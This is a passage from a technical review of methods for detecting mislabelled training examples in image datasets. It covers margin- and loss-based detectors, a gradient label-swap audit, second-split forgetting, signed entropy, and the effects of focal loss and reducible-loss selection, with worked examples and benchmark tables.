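| Dataset | Removed | Test error before | Test error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVision50 | 17.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| Clothing1M | 10.7% | 33.5% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 19.9% | 49.3% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet | 2.7% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

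On CIFAR-100, removing random images always raised the error, and the extra class set the cut-off almost exactly where removing low-margin images reduced the error most. The method flagged few images on ImageNet, which Pleiss and colleagues attributed to careful annotation. Volkov and colleagues later found wrong labels on 12% of the validation set. If the training set is similar, the method missed most of the wrong labels there.

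The extra-class method misses wrong labels under pairwise noise. Suppose 40% of birds have the label "dog", one picture in eleven is in the extra class, and a tenth of the way into training the network has learned only the proportions of labels among birds. The network then gives a bird picture 55% for "bird", 36% for "dog" and 9% for the extra class. The logit margin is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, so a bird labelled "dog" has a margin of ln(0.36/0.55) = −0.4, while a bird in the extra class has ln(0.09/0.55) = −1.8. The method misses the wrong label because its margin is much higher than those of the examples that set the threshold. Under 40% symmetric noise, each wrong class gets only 4%, so a mislabelled bird has a margin of −2.6 and the method catches it.

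The same arithmetic predicts that the method will fail at 20% pairwise noise (−1.4 against −2.1), but Pleiss and colleagues measured high precision and recall there. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that the method flags. The 99th percentile of the extra-class pictures probably lies far enough above their average to make up the difference. At 40% noise it no longer does. Recall was low, and removing the flagged pictures lowered the test error on CIFAR-10 only from 43.7% to 41.3%.

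### Which detector works best

Detectors differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to see why one beats another. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, break them down into three choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Whose predictions | in-sample, from a network that trained on the picture, or out-of-sample |
| Measure of disagreement with the label | loss, Jensen–Shannon divergence (a bounded relative of the loss), logit margin, or simply whether the prediction differs |
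| Aggregation over epochs | last epoch only, average of the measure, average of the probabilities, average of the weights, learning time, or clustering |

Methods for detecting wrong labels can be described by which predictions they use, how they score them and which epochs they draw on. Small-loss selection and area under the margin, for example, both use in-sample predictions, but the first takes the loss at the last epoch and the second averages the logit margin over epochs. Describing methods this way also revealed combinations that nobody had tried, and eight of them were then tested.

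The metric assumes that someone checks as many pictures as there are wrong labels, starting with the most suspicious, and corrects every error they find. The score is the false negative rate, the share of wrong labels that remain. If 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong and the 2,000 most suspicious pictures include 1,500 of them, the rate is 25%. A perfect detector would score 0% here, and a random ordering about 80%. Setting the number of pictures to check requires knowing the noise rate, which is fine for comparing detectors, but a user would not know it.

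The most reliable method was one of the new combinations. It averages each class's in-sample probability over all epochs, giving $\bar p_j$, and then takes the logit margin of the averages:

$$\ln \bar p_y - \max_{j\neq y}\, \ln \bar p_j$$

The crab labelled "lobster" in the six-epoch example above had an average probability of 0.20 for "lobster". If "crab" averaged 0.70, its margin is ln(0.20/0.70) = −1.25. The cluttered lobster averaged 0.50 for "lobster", so its margin cannot be negative, because no other class can average more than 0.50.

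The false negative rates on real label noise were as follows. The last row is what a random ordering would miss.

| Method | CIFAR-10N aggregate (9.0% wrong) | CIFAR-10N worst (40.2%) | Clothing1M (38.3%) | Food-101N (18.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probabilities, logit margin | 23.4% | 12.6% | 28.4% | 35.1% |
| Average logit margin (area under the margin) | 23.9% | 13.1% | 29.1% | 37.7% |
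| Average probabilities, loss | 25.2% | 15.4% | 31.6% | 33.1% |
| Last epoch, loss (small-loss selection) | 33.9% | 15.8% | 32.3% | 43.8% |
| Learning time | 47.1% | 30.0% | 44.9% | 42.8% |
| Confident learning, out-of-sample | 52.5% | 27.8% | 41.6% | 66.3% |
| Random ordering | 91.0% | 59.8% | 61.7% | 81.5% |

Pickler and colleagues' new combination was the best method on the first three datasets. On Food-101N, the loss did better than the margin, and they could not explain why. Across all 17 settings, which include synthetic noise and tabular data as well as images, the combination ranked near the top but was not always first.

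The margin helps most when mislabelled examples of a class tend to get the same wrong label. Suppose a hard but correctly labelled picture gets 30% for its label and at most 10% for any other class, while a mislabelled bird gets 30% for "dog" and 60% for "bird". Both have a loss of 1.2, but their margins are +1.1 and −0.7. On CIFAR-100 with 20% pairwise noise, the loss of the averaged probabilities missed 41.4% of the wrong labels, while the margin missed 17.7%. With 20% symmetric noise, they missed 9.8% and 9.5%.

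Out-of-sample predictions usually worked worse than in-sample ones, even though they took several times as much computation. For the average logit margin on CIFAR-10 with pairwise noise, they raised the false negative rate from 8.3% to 18.7%. Pickler and colleagues suggest this is because each network trains on less data and because scores from different networks may not be comparable.

The metric partly explains confident learning's poor results. Confident learning decides for itself how many pictures to flag, and when that number is below the budget, the rest are chosen at random. Pickler and colleagues therefore also compared the two methods with the budget set to the number of pictures that confident learning flagged. Confident learning still missed more than the other method, 31.4% against 24.9% on the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N and 68.1% against 40.5% on Food-101N.

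These results come from fairly small convolutional networks. Pickler and colleagues chose the length of each training run by its accuracy on held-out data with noisy labels, so most of the image networks stopped before they had memorised many wrong labels. Where networks had memorised wrong labels, as on some tabular datasets, methods that use only the last epoch did much worse than methods that average over epochs.

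### When the network has already fitted its wrong labels

Someone who takes over a trained network and its training set may have no record of the training run. If the network has fitted its wrong labels, its final predictions agree with nearly all of them, so the loss, the margin and the prediction give little evidence of which labels are wrong. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a method for this case called the label-swap audit.

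The audit relies on the gradient of each example's loss. If $p_y$ is the probability of the label $y$, that gradient is

$$\nabla \ell(y) = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla \varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the logit of $y$ minus a weighted average of the other logits. Fitting a label drives $1-p_y$ towards zero, so the whole gradient shrinks. Li and colleagues cancel this factor by taking the size of every entry of the gradient $g$ and dividing by the total:

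$$q = \frac{|g|}{\|g\|_1}$$

If an image of a cat is labelled "dog", the network might give it probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for truck early in training. The errors at the output, probability minus label, are then 0.6, −0.7 and 0.1. Once the network has fitted the label, the probabilities might be 0.006, 0.993 and 0.001, and the errors 0.006, −0.007 and 0.001. These errors are a hundred times smaller, but the three classes still account for 43%, 50% and 7% of the total absolute error.

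The audit uses gradients from the last four blocks of the network, where each gradient combines the picture's content with an error signal that depends on the label. A cat labelled "dog" has the content of a cat and the errors of a dog, so its normalised gradient fits neither class well. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the normalised gradient of each training example under its given label, and average these within each labelled class.
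2. Compare each example with the class averages by cosine similarity. Its margin is the similarity to its own class minus the highest similarity to another.
3. Swap its label for the most similar other class, and recompute the gradient and the margin.
4. Flag the example if the margin is higher under the swapped label.

Suppose the gradient of the cat labelled "dog" has a similarity of 0.70 to dogs and 0.72 to cats, a margin of −0.02. Relabelled "cat", it might have a similarity of 0.90 to cats and 0.65 to dogs, a margin of 0.25, so the audit flags it and suggests "cat". Comparing an example's two margins needs no threshold, and it still works when the class averages contain many wrong labels. After two epochs of training on CIFAR-10 with 58% of the labels wrong, only 4% of examples had a negative margin under their given label, but the swap test flagged 59%.

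Li and colleagues fine-tuned two networks pretrained on ImageNet, a small Vision Transformer (ViT-S) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-T), for 40 epochs, by which point they had fitted 99% to 100% of the wrong labels. The table gives the AUC on the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

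| Score | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| Label-swap audit, final network | 0.965 | 0.954 |
| Loss, final network | 0.757 | 0.741 |
| Gradient size, final network | 0.748 | 0.735 |
| Self-influence, final network | 0.747 | 0.733 |
| TracIn, five saved copies | 0.934 | 0.948 |
| Loss after epoch 2 | 0.980 | 0.981 |

Using only the margin under the given label, without the swap, gave 0.94 to 0.96. Without the normalising step, the AUC on ViT-S dropped to 0.784.

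Self-influence estimates how much a training step on an example would lower that example's loss. Training on other examples does little to lower a memorised example's loss, so its self-influence should be high. But the estimate is essentially the squared size of the gradient, which shrinks along with the loss once the network has fitted the label. TracIn avoids this by adding up self-influence over copies of the network saved during training. Over 22 combinations of network and label noise, TracIn's average AUC was 0.935 and the audit's was 0.949, a difference that was not statistically significant.

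If an early copy of the network exists, there is little reason to use the final one to look for wrong labels, because the plain loss after epoch 2 detected them better than any score from the final network. The normalising step removes the factor $1-p_y$ but cannot undo the other changes that 40 epochs of fitting made to the gradient.

The audit takes 14 to 27 seconds for 5,000 pictures on one graphics card. The owner of a private dataset can run it and give an outside auditor only 24 numbers per CIFAR-10 picture. It works less well on text, where its average AUC over nine settings was 0.723, but the other scores of the final model reached at most 0.58.

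### Estimating the noise rate from the flags

The share of examples that the audit flags serves as its estimate of the noise rate. If a share $\rho$ of $N$ labels is wrong, the audit catches $\rho N R$ of them, where $R$ is its recall. These make up a fraction $P$ of everything it flags, where $P$ is its precision, so

$$\text{reading} = \rho\,\frac{R}{P}$$

On the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, the audit with ViT-S had a recall of 0.716 and a precision of 0.973. It flagged 28.9% of the audited pictures, while 39.4% were actually mislabelled. Predictions differed from the labels on only 0.6% of examples, so a user relying on predictions would have thought the dataset almost clean. On clean CIFAR-10, the audit flagged 0.2%.

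Li and colleagues describe the estimated noise rate as a lower bound. It usually was one, because the flags had higher precision than recall, but the estimate is too high when recall exceeds precision. This happened on 1,000 species from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, with 40% symmetric noise. Recall was 0.974, precision was 0.916 and the estimate was 42.5%. The estimate can also be far too low, as on CIFAR-100N, where it was 19.2% and the true rate was 41.3%.

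### Retraining without the flagged examples

Removing the examples the audit flagged and retraining from scratch raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points either way. For ViT-S, Li and colleagues also tried removing the same number of examples with the highest final loss and, separately, removing the examples flagged by confident learning.

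| Labels | Nothing removed | Audit's flags | Highest loss | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N aggregate | 94.6% | 96.3% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10N worst | 72.1% | 89.1% | 81.0% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 48.1% | 94.7% | 75.5% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100N | 68.9% | 75.7% | 73.0% | 78.9% |
| Food-101N | 80.3% | 82.2% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Average of 11 settings | 77.3% | 90.2% | 85.8% | 90.3% |

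The gains in the first column are larger than most users would see. Li and colleagues trained far past the epoch with the best test accuracy to make the networks fit the wrong labels, and stopping earlier would have avoided part of the damage. On clean datasets, the audit removed at most 1.2% of the images, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.13 points.

The audit and confident learning perform equally well on average, but each does better on a different kind of noise. Confident learning gave higher accuracy on all six sets of human or web labels, while the audit gave higher accuracy on four of the five sets with symmetric noise. On CIFAR-100N, confident learning found about 70% of the wrong labels and the audit found 45%. Confident learning needs the original training recipe and four more training runs, which took about 23 minutes on CIFAR. It looks like the better choice for human errors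 when the recipe and the compute for those runs are available.

Confident learning did much better in Li and colleagues' comparison than in the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues, but the comparisons differ. Li and colleagues used pretrained networks, which probably suffer less from training on three quarters of the data. They also compared confident learning with scores from a network that had already memorised its labels, whereas Pickler and colleagues compared it with records of the whole training run.

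### Errors between easily confused classes

In CIFAR-100N, 35% of the wrong labels name a class from the same broad group as the true one, such as one kind of tree for another. The audit on ViT-S found 28% of these errors and 54% of the other wrong labels. On the iNaturalist photographs, it found 97% of the labels that Li and colleagues had changed to a random species, but only 49% of those they had changed to a related one.

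Wrong labels are also harder to detect on pictures that people find difficult. Li and colleagues trained on the CIFAR-10H pictures, using one randomly chosen annotator's label for each. Of the wrong labels, 62% were on pictures where fewer than 90% of annotators had chosen the true class, compared with 10% of the correct labels. The audit found between 11% and 18% of the wrong labels on those pictures, and 39% of the wrong labels on the rest.

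Other detectors have the same weakness. When 40% of the labels in every CIFAR-100 class were changed to a similar class, confident learning had an AUC of 0.691, against 0.935 for the audit. Confident learning uses out-of-sample probabilities from networks that also learn the common confusion, so they predict the wrong label for pictures they have never seen. If the error rate in a class is high enough, detection fails completely. In the subset of Clothing1M with verified labels, one of the 14 classes has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and Pickler and colleagues found that most detectors did no better on that class than a random ordering.

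## Telling hard examples from mislabelled ones

A detector of wrong labels can score well even if it cannot tell hard examples from mislabelled ones. Suppose a dataset has 100 wrong labels, 50 hard but correctly labelled pictures and 850 easy ones. A detector that ranks the hard pictures as most suspicious, then the wrong labels, then the easy pictures still has an AUC of 850/900 = 0.94, because AUC compares wrong labels with all the correct ones, most of which are easy. Testing whether a detector can separate hard pictures from mislabelled ones requires knowing which correctly labelled pictures are hard, so some researchers have created hard examples on purpose, just as others create wrong labels.

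### Distance from the class centre

Forouzesh and Thiran made three versions of Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. In each version, the classes range over five levels of difficulty.

- **Small classes.** Each step up in difficulty halves the number of pictures, so the hardest classes have a sixteenth as many as the easiest.
- **Varied classes.** All classes have the same number of pictures, but the easiest contain only a sixteenth as many distinct photographs, each in 16 altered versions. The hardest classes keep all their original photographs.
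- **Near the boundary.** A strong classifier shows how to change the pixels of a picture to make its label less likely. Forouzesh and Thiran shifted pictures slightly in that direction, further for harder classes, and kept those that the classifier still got right.

They then gave random labels to between 0% and 40% of the pictures in each class, about 20% overall. Loss rose and confidence fell with both more noise and more hardness. The average margin and most other scores also moved in the same direction with noise as with at least one of the three kinds of hardness.

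The exception was a picture's distance from the centre of its labelled class:

$$d(x,y) = \Big\| h(x) - \frac{1}{|X_y|}\sum_{x'\in X_y} h(x') \Big\|$$

Here $h(x)$ is the vector that the network's last layer receives for picture $x$, and $X_y$ is the set of training pictures labelled $y$. Pictures in a hard class still look alike, so their vectors move closer together during training, even while the network misclassifies many of them. A crab labelled "lobster" looks different from the pictures of lobsters, and its vector tends to stay further from theirs. This difference in distance is largest midway through training, so Forouzesh and Thiran measure the distance at the first epoch with at least 50% training accuracy.

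An older, adaptive version of this distance calculates the centre mostly from pictures that the network assigns to the class. A hard class may have few such pictures, which makes the centre unreliable. On the small-classes data, replacing the adaptive distance with the new one raised the share of hard examples that the filter kept from 1% to 47%, but lowered the share of wrong labels it caught from 69% to 58%.

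To identify the easy pictures, the full filter also uses accuracy over training, which is the share of epochs in which the network predicts the given label. A Gaussian mixture model groups the pictures into three clusters by accuracy and distance, and the filter removes the cluster with low accuracy and large distance. With only two clusters, many hard and mislabelled pictures fell into the same one.

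The table shows the share of wrong labels each filter caught, then the share of the hardest correctly labelled pictures it kept.

| Filter | Small classes | Varied classes | Near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin, lower half removed | 86% / 0.1% | 90% / 37% | 99% / 51% |
| Final loss, mixture model | 10% / 57% | 34% / 66% | 22% / 79% |
| Loss summed over training, mixture model | 52% / 12% | 63% / 69% | 97% / 70% |
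| Accuracy and centre distance, mixture model | 46% / 61% | 43% / 68% | 68% / 77% |

A filter that removed 30% of the pictures at random would catch 30% of the wrong labels and keep 70% of the hard pictures, so the two figures would add up to 100%, as they would for any other share removed at random. On small classes, the two-feature filter's total is 107%, so it barely separates hard pictures from mislabelled ones, and the other three filters do worse than chance. On the other two datasets, the summed loss separates them better than the two-feature filter does. The margin filter is at a disadvantage because it always removes half the data, whereas the method of Pleiss and colleagues sets its own cut-off.

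The two-feature filter's advantage on small classes carried over to test accuracy. A network trained on the examples it kept reached 34.9%, compared with 30.3% for the summed loss. On the other two datasets, the summed loss gave higher accuracy by less than a percentage point.

The experiments above all used random wrong labels. Forouzesh and Thiran also tried the filter on the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N, which contain human errors. Test accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 86.2% for the summed loss, and the filter removed 10% of the pictures, close to the true noise rate of 9%. They did not report how many hard pictures the filter kept or how many wrong labels it caught, though they could have checked the wrong labels against the official CIFAR-10 labels.

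The design also assigns difficulty to whole classes, so a hard picture usually still resembles the rest of its class. This largely leaves out pictures that are hard because they are atypical. An underwater penguin labelled "bird" is one example, and it probably lies far from the centre of the bird class, as a fish mislabelled "bird" would.

### Forgetting on a second half of the data

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, look at what a network forgets instead of what it learns:

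1. Split the training set at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Train a network on A until it predicts every given label in A, including the wrong ones.
3. Continue training the same network on B alone.
4. After each epoch, check its predictions on A.

A picture's second-split forgetting time is the epoch of training on B from which the network never again predicts the picture's given label. Suppose A contains an ordinary airplane labelled "frog" and the underwater penguin labelled "bird". B contains thousands of correctly labelled airplanes, and training on them also raises the mislabelled airplane's logit for "airplane", so the network soon stops predicting "frog" for it. If nothing in B resembles the penguin, training on B doesn't push its prediction in any particular direction, and the network keeps predicting "bird" for longer.

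Maini and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier with two classes and many more inputs than examples. Define an example's margin as positive when the classifier predicts its given label. After $T$ steps on A and $t$ steps on B, the margins are roughly

$$m_{\text{rare}} \approx \log T + \text{noise}, \qquad m_{\text{wrong}} \approx \log T - S\,B(t) + \text{noise}$$

$S$ measures the strength of the pattern that the mislabelled example shares with its true group, and $B(t)$ is the total weight that training has put on members of that group in the second half. If $\log T$ is 7 and $S\,B(t)$ grows by 1 per epoch, then after ten epochs the mislabelled example has a margin of about −3 and the rare one still has a margin of about 7, apart from noise. As the number of inputs grows, with a fixed share of them carrying the pattern, the probability that there is a moment when the mislabelled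 example has a negative margin and the rare one a positive margin approaches 1. Training on B forever removes the difference. The prediction for the rare example is then equally likely to be right or wrong, while the mislabelled one ends up with its true class.

The proof assumes that B contains only correctly labelled examples from common groups, and that the mislabelled example also comes from a common group. The experiments don't meet the first assumption, because Maini and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in both halves at random. They then measured the AUC for detecting the changed labels in A.

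| Dataset | Learning time | Accuracy over training | Mean confidence | Forgetting time | Learning and forgetting combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.926 |

Mean confidence did better than forgetting time on CIFAR-10, and accuracy over training did better on CIFAR-100, although the paper says that forgetting time beats the alternatives on every dataset. Combining forgetting time with learning time did best on all three datasets, which suggests that training on the second half of the data adds information that the first run lacks.

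Two further experiments tested hard examples directly. In the first, MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs shared the same four labels, with 10% label noise. The network learned many correctly labelled photographs as late as the mislabelled pictures, but it forgot the mislabelled ones much sooner. The second used the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100 as classes, each with five subclasses of between 32 and 500 pictures. The network learned pictures from small subclasses later, but forgetting time hardly depended on subclass size.

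The second result is weaker evidence about rare pictures than it seems. Even the smallest subclass had about 16 pictures in each half, so training on B kept reinforcing what the network had learned about that subclass. A singleton in Feldman's sense would have no similar pictures in B to reinforce it.

The method has several weak points:

- **Wrong labels in rare groups.** The supplement to *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* repeats a simulation with the wrong labels placed in rare groups. The network then forgets them about as slowly as rare examples with correct labels, because B contains almost nothing to contradict them.
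- **Correct exceptions to a shortcut.** In a network trained to tell horses from airplanes, the first pictures forgotten included horses against a blue sky and airplanes on green backgrounds. Their labels are correct, but B is full of airplanes against the sky. Removing these pictures would discard the examples that discourage the network from relying on the background.
- **The learning rate.** If the learning rate on B is very low, the network forgets almost nothing, and if it is very high, it forgets everything.

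Maini and colleagues added only random wrong labels to their image datasets, but systematic human errors should be harder to detect. For example, ImageNet's "tiger cat" class contains many tigers, and a random split would put about half of them in B, where they would reinforce the wrong label instead of contradicting it.

### Entropy and agreement with the label

The entropy of a network's predicted probabilities is

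$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* reports that the entropy of a network's predictions fell steadily during training for correctly labelled medical images but stayed high for mislabelled ones. However, a correctly labelled picture of a mole and one mislabelled "melanoma" could have almost identical entropy curves, because the entropy at each epoch is calculated from the prediction alone, without the given label.

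The proposed correction gives entropy a sign. At each epoch, the signed entropy is $+H$ if the network predicts the given label and $-H$ if it does not, and the signed entropy integral adds these values over all epochs. Suppose the cluttered lobster and the mislabelled crab from the earlier six-epoch example both have entropies of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The plain sum is 4.5 for both. The network called the cluttered picture a lobster at epochs 2, 4, 5 and 6, and the crab a lobster only at epoch 6:

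- Cluttered lobster: −1.0 + 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.9
- Crab: −1.0 − 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.6 + 0.5 = −3.5

The cut-off is the average score of an extra, made-up class. The area under the margin method also uses such a class, but sets its cut-off at a percentile of the scores. Recording the scores made training about 6.5% slower.

The researchers tested the method on skin lesions, retinal photographs and prostate tissue, adding either symmetric noise or a more realistic kind that moved labels more often to classes a reference network confused with the true one. In the second kind, the probability still depended only on the class. They also tested the method on CIFAR-100N and on chest X-rays with labels taken from written reports. For the X-rays, they treated the majority vote of five radiologists as the truth.

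They report F1, which combines precision and recall. F1 is high for any method when many labels are wrong, so the table includes the score for flagging every picture. The skin and prostate columns use the class-dependent noise.

| Method | Skin, 10% wrong | Skin, 50% wrong | Prostate, 10% wrong | Prostate, 50% wrong | CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 18.2 | 66.7 | 18.2 | 66.7 | 57.3 |
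| Plain entropy, summed | 35.3 | 63.7 | 51.8 | 65.9 | not reported |
| Area under the margin | 43.0 | 71.4 | 61.3 | 76.5 | 74.5 |
| Signed entropy, summed | 47.8 | 79.9 | 73.2 | 81.9 | 81.4 |

The sign accounts for much of the result, since without it the method does worse at 50% noise than flagging every label. With it, the method also scored highest on the chest X-rays, at 83.6 compared with 80.3 for area under the margin. These are the best results for human labels among the methods in this section, but they measure how well the method finds wrong labels overall. The evidence that it spares hard images is mainly average curves for groups of 200 images. On prostate tissue with 50% noise, it wrongly flagged between 14% and 26% of the correct labels in each class, and the paper does not report how many of those were on hard images.

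Removing the examples with the lowest signed sums may not spare all the hard ones. If every epoch had the same entropy, the signed sum would just be a rescaled accuracy over training, and Forouzesh and Thiran found that removing the half of the data with the lowest such accuracy kept only 0.3% of the hard examples in small classes. Entropy also tends to fall during training, so a hard image that the network learns late has large negative terms early and only small positive ones afterwards. The paper excludes ambiguous images, for which more than one label may be right.

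### Thirteen scores on several kinds of hardness

Seedat and colleagues compared difficulty scores using a toolkit called H-CAT, covering more than 14,000 combinations of score, hardness, dataset, network and random seed. They tested whether each score could find the pictures they had made hard or mislabelled. Scores based on probabilities or margins over training, such as mean confidence and area under the margin, worked best across the tests.

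The scores are good at finding unusual pictures of every kind, but not at telling the kinds apart. Nearly every test added one kind of hardness to otherwise ordinary data, so a score did well if it gave extreme values to mislabelled pictures in one test and to atypical pictures in another. When a dataset contains both, the same score puts both at the suspicious end of the ranking. A few tests combined two kinds, such as damaged images with wrong labels, but they measured only whether the scores could still find the affected pictures.

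One of the 13 scores in H-CAT is the distance from a class's centre in feature space. Forouzesh and Thiran use a similar measure, but they take the straight-line distance halfway through training, whereas H-CAT uses the angle between vectors. Seedat and colleagues recommend such distance-based scores mainly for cases where the pictures, rather than the labels, have changed. This supports the worry that an atypical but correctly labelled picture will also lie far from the centre.

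H-CAT's noise types include symmetric noise, asymmetric noise and a type that Seedat and colleagues call instance-specific. For images, the instance-specific type changes labels using a list of likely confusions for each class, such as "automobile" to "truck" or 1 to 7. Every automobile is equally likely to be labelled a truck, however clear the photograph, so this is asymmetric noise as defined here. The benchmark therefore does not show how well the scores handle human errors, which are more common on difficult pictures. It also leaves out second-split forgetting, because it covers only scores that need no extra data or training stage.

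### When the evidence runs out

Feldman's argument implies that a learner with only the training examples cannot tell a useful rare example from a useless one, or from some mislabelled ones. The methods above are consistent with this because they rely on similar pictures. Using a second half of the data provides new labels for similar pictures, and the distance from the class centre shows whether a picture resembles others with the same label. Both can expose an ordinary airplane labelled "frog", but neither helps much when the dataset contains no closely similar pictures.

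How much a label is worth in that case depends on how people make mistakes. Suppose networks trained without the underwater penguin give it a 15% chance of being a bird and an 85% chance of being a fish, and treat these as fair estimates. Its label is "bird". Let $a$ be the chance that annotators label a bird like this one "bird", and $e$ the chance that they label a similar-looking fish "bird". The probability that the label is correct is then

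$$\frac{0.15\,a}{0.15\,a + 0.85\,e}$$

| Type of noise | $a$ | $e$ | Chance that "bird" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 10%, ten classes | 0.9 | 0.011 | 93% |
| Pairwise, 10%, fish become birds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 61% |
| People often mistake this kind of fish for a bird | 0.9 | 0.4 | 28% |

The picture, the label and the network are the same in all three rows. Under symmetric noise, a plausible label on a strange picture is nearly always right, because a random error rarely produces the one wrong class that seems plausible. This is one reason tests with random flips make hard and mislabelled examples look easier to separate than they are.

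A dataset can reveal $e$ only if it contains enough similar pictures. Models of symmetric and class-dependent noise avoid this problem by assuming that all pictures of a class are equally likely to have a wrong label, as Islam and colleagues note. Methods that allow noise to vary between pictures need another assumption. For two classes, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1 for every picture, not just on average. In the notation above, $e$ must be smaller than $a$. If annotators label a certain kind of picture "horned viper" 90% of the time, whether it shows a horned viper or a sidewinder, then $e = a$ and the label gives no information about which snake the picture shows.

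Pretrained encoders can help because they bring in evidence from outside the dataset. A network trained on millions of web pictures may represent underwater penguins well even if the training set has only one. Comparisons in the signed-entropy paper suggest that this works when the encoder represents the subject well. SIMIFEAT, one of the methods compared, uses a pretrained model to find each picture's nearest neighbours and looks for labels that disagree with theirs. On CIFAR-100N it had an F1 of 79.2, compared with 74.5 for area under the margin, which uses the training run. On skin lesions with 50% class-dependent noise, SIMIFEAT had only 46.2, compared with 71.4 for area under the margin. An encoder trained on web pictures can also repeat the web's mistakes, so it may be least useful for pairs like the horned viper and the sidewinder, which most people who post photographs cannot tell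 apart.

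## Keeping, removing or up-weighting hard examples

In a dataset with few wrong labels, the network can still learn from most high-loss examples. Several methods therefore concentrate training on hard examples, or shrink the dataset by removing easy ones. A wrong label also produces a high loss, so on noisy data the same methods can concentrate training on mislabelled examples.

### Focal loss and hard example mining

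An object detector, which finds and classifies the objects in a photograph, may check thousands of regions per picture, nearly all of them plain background. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, traced the weak accuracy of simple detectors to this imbalance. Each easy region has a tiny loss, but together they swamp the few regions that contain objects. Their focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the right answer:

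$$\text{FL}(p) = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the given label, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly easy examples lose weight. With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary cross-entropy. With $\gamma = 2$ the weights are as follows:

| Example | $p$ | Cross-entropy | Weight $(1-p)^2$ | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.00105 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.81 | 1.87 |

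Suppose a photograph has 10,000 of these easy regions and 10 hard ones. The easy regions make up 98% of the total loss under cross-entropy and 36% under focal loss. A common version of focal loss, given in *Focal Loss Dense Detector for Vehicle Surveillance* (2018), also multiplies the loss by a fixed weight for each class.

The focal loss factor depends only on $p$. The half-trained network in the opening section gave "lobster" a probability of 5% for both the cluttered lobster and the mislabelled crab, so both get a weight of 0.90.

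Online hard example mining goes further and skips the easy examples. It computes the loss for a large batch and updates the weights using only the examples with the highest loss. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, tested this rule on image classification, keeping a tenth of each large batch. They compared it with choosing the tenth at random and with their own rule, reducible loss. The table gives final test accuracy.

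| Dataset | Random choice | Highest loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% label noise | 85% | 28% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% label noise | 50% | 4% | 60% |
| Clothing1M | 70% | 65% | 72% |

Hard example mining helped on clean CIFAR-10 but failed badly when a tenth of the labels were random. A batch of 320 pictures then contains about 32 wrong labels, and mining keeps only the 32 pictures with the highest losses. Once the network has learned the ordinary pictures, the mislabelled ones have the highest losses and can make up nearly all of the pictures kept.

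### Reducible loss

Mindermann and colleagues wanted to pick the example that would most reduce the loss on held-out pictures if the network trained on it. Trying out every candidate would take far too long, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. If learning a training label makes the held-out labels easier to predict, then learning the held-out labels makes that training label easier to predict by the same amount. The score of a picture $x$ with label $y$ becomes

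$$L[y \mid x; D_t] - L[y \mid x; D_{ho}]$$

The first term is the loss of the current network, trained on the data $D_t$. The second is the loss of a separate network trained only on the held-out data $D_{ho}$. The exact formula requires training this second network on $D_t$ as well, but Mindermann and colleagues leave it fixed to save computation.

Some invented losses show how the rule behaves:

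| Picture | Current loss | Held-out network's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical lobster | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Cluttered lobster | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Crab labelled "lobster" | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Underwater penguin labelled "bird" | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

The rule picks the cluttered lobster, whose label a network can work out from other pictures. It skips the typical lobster because the network has already learned it, and the crab because its label can't be predicted from any amount of held-out data. It also skips the penguin because nothing in the held-out data looks like it. But according to Feldman's theory, a network should fit this kind of singleton, because no other example supplies its label.

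Mindermann and colleagues consider neglecting outliers an advantage, because similar pictures rarely appear in testing. To check this, they built a version of CIFAR-100 in which 80% of the pictures came from 20 of the 100 classes. Their rule chose somewhat fewer pictures from the rare classes than random selection did, while mining chose more. They warn that this kind of selection could affect accuracy on minority groups.

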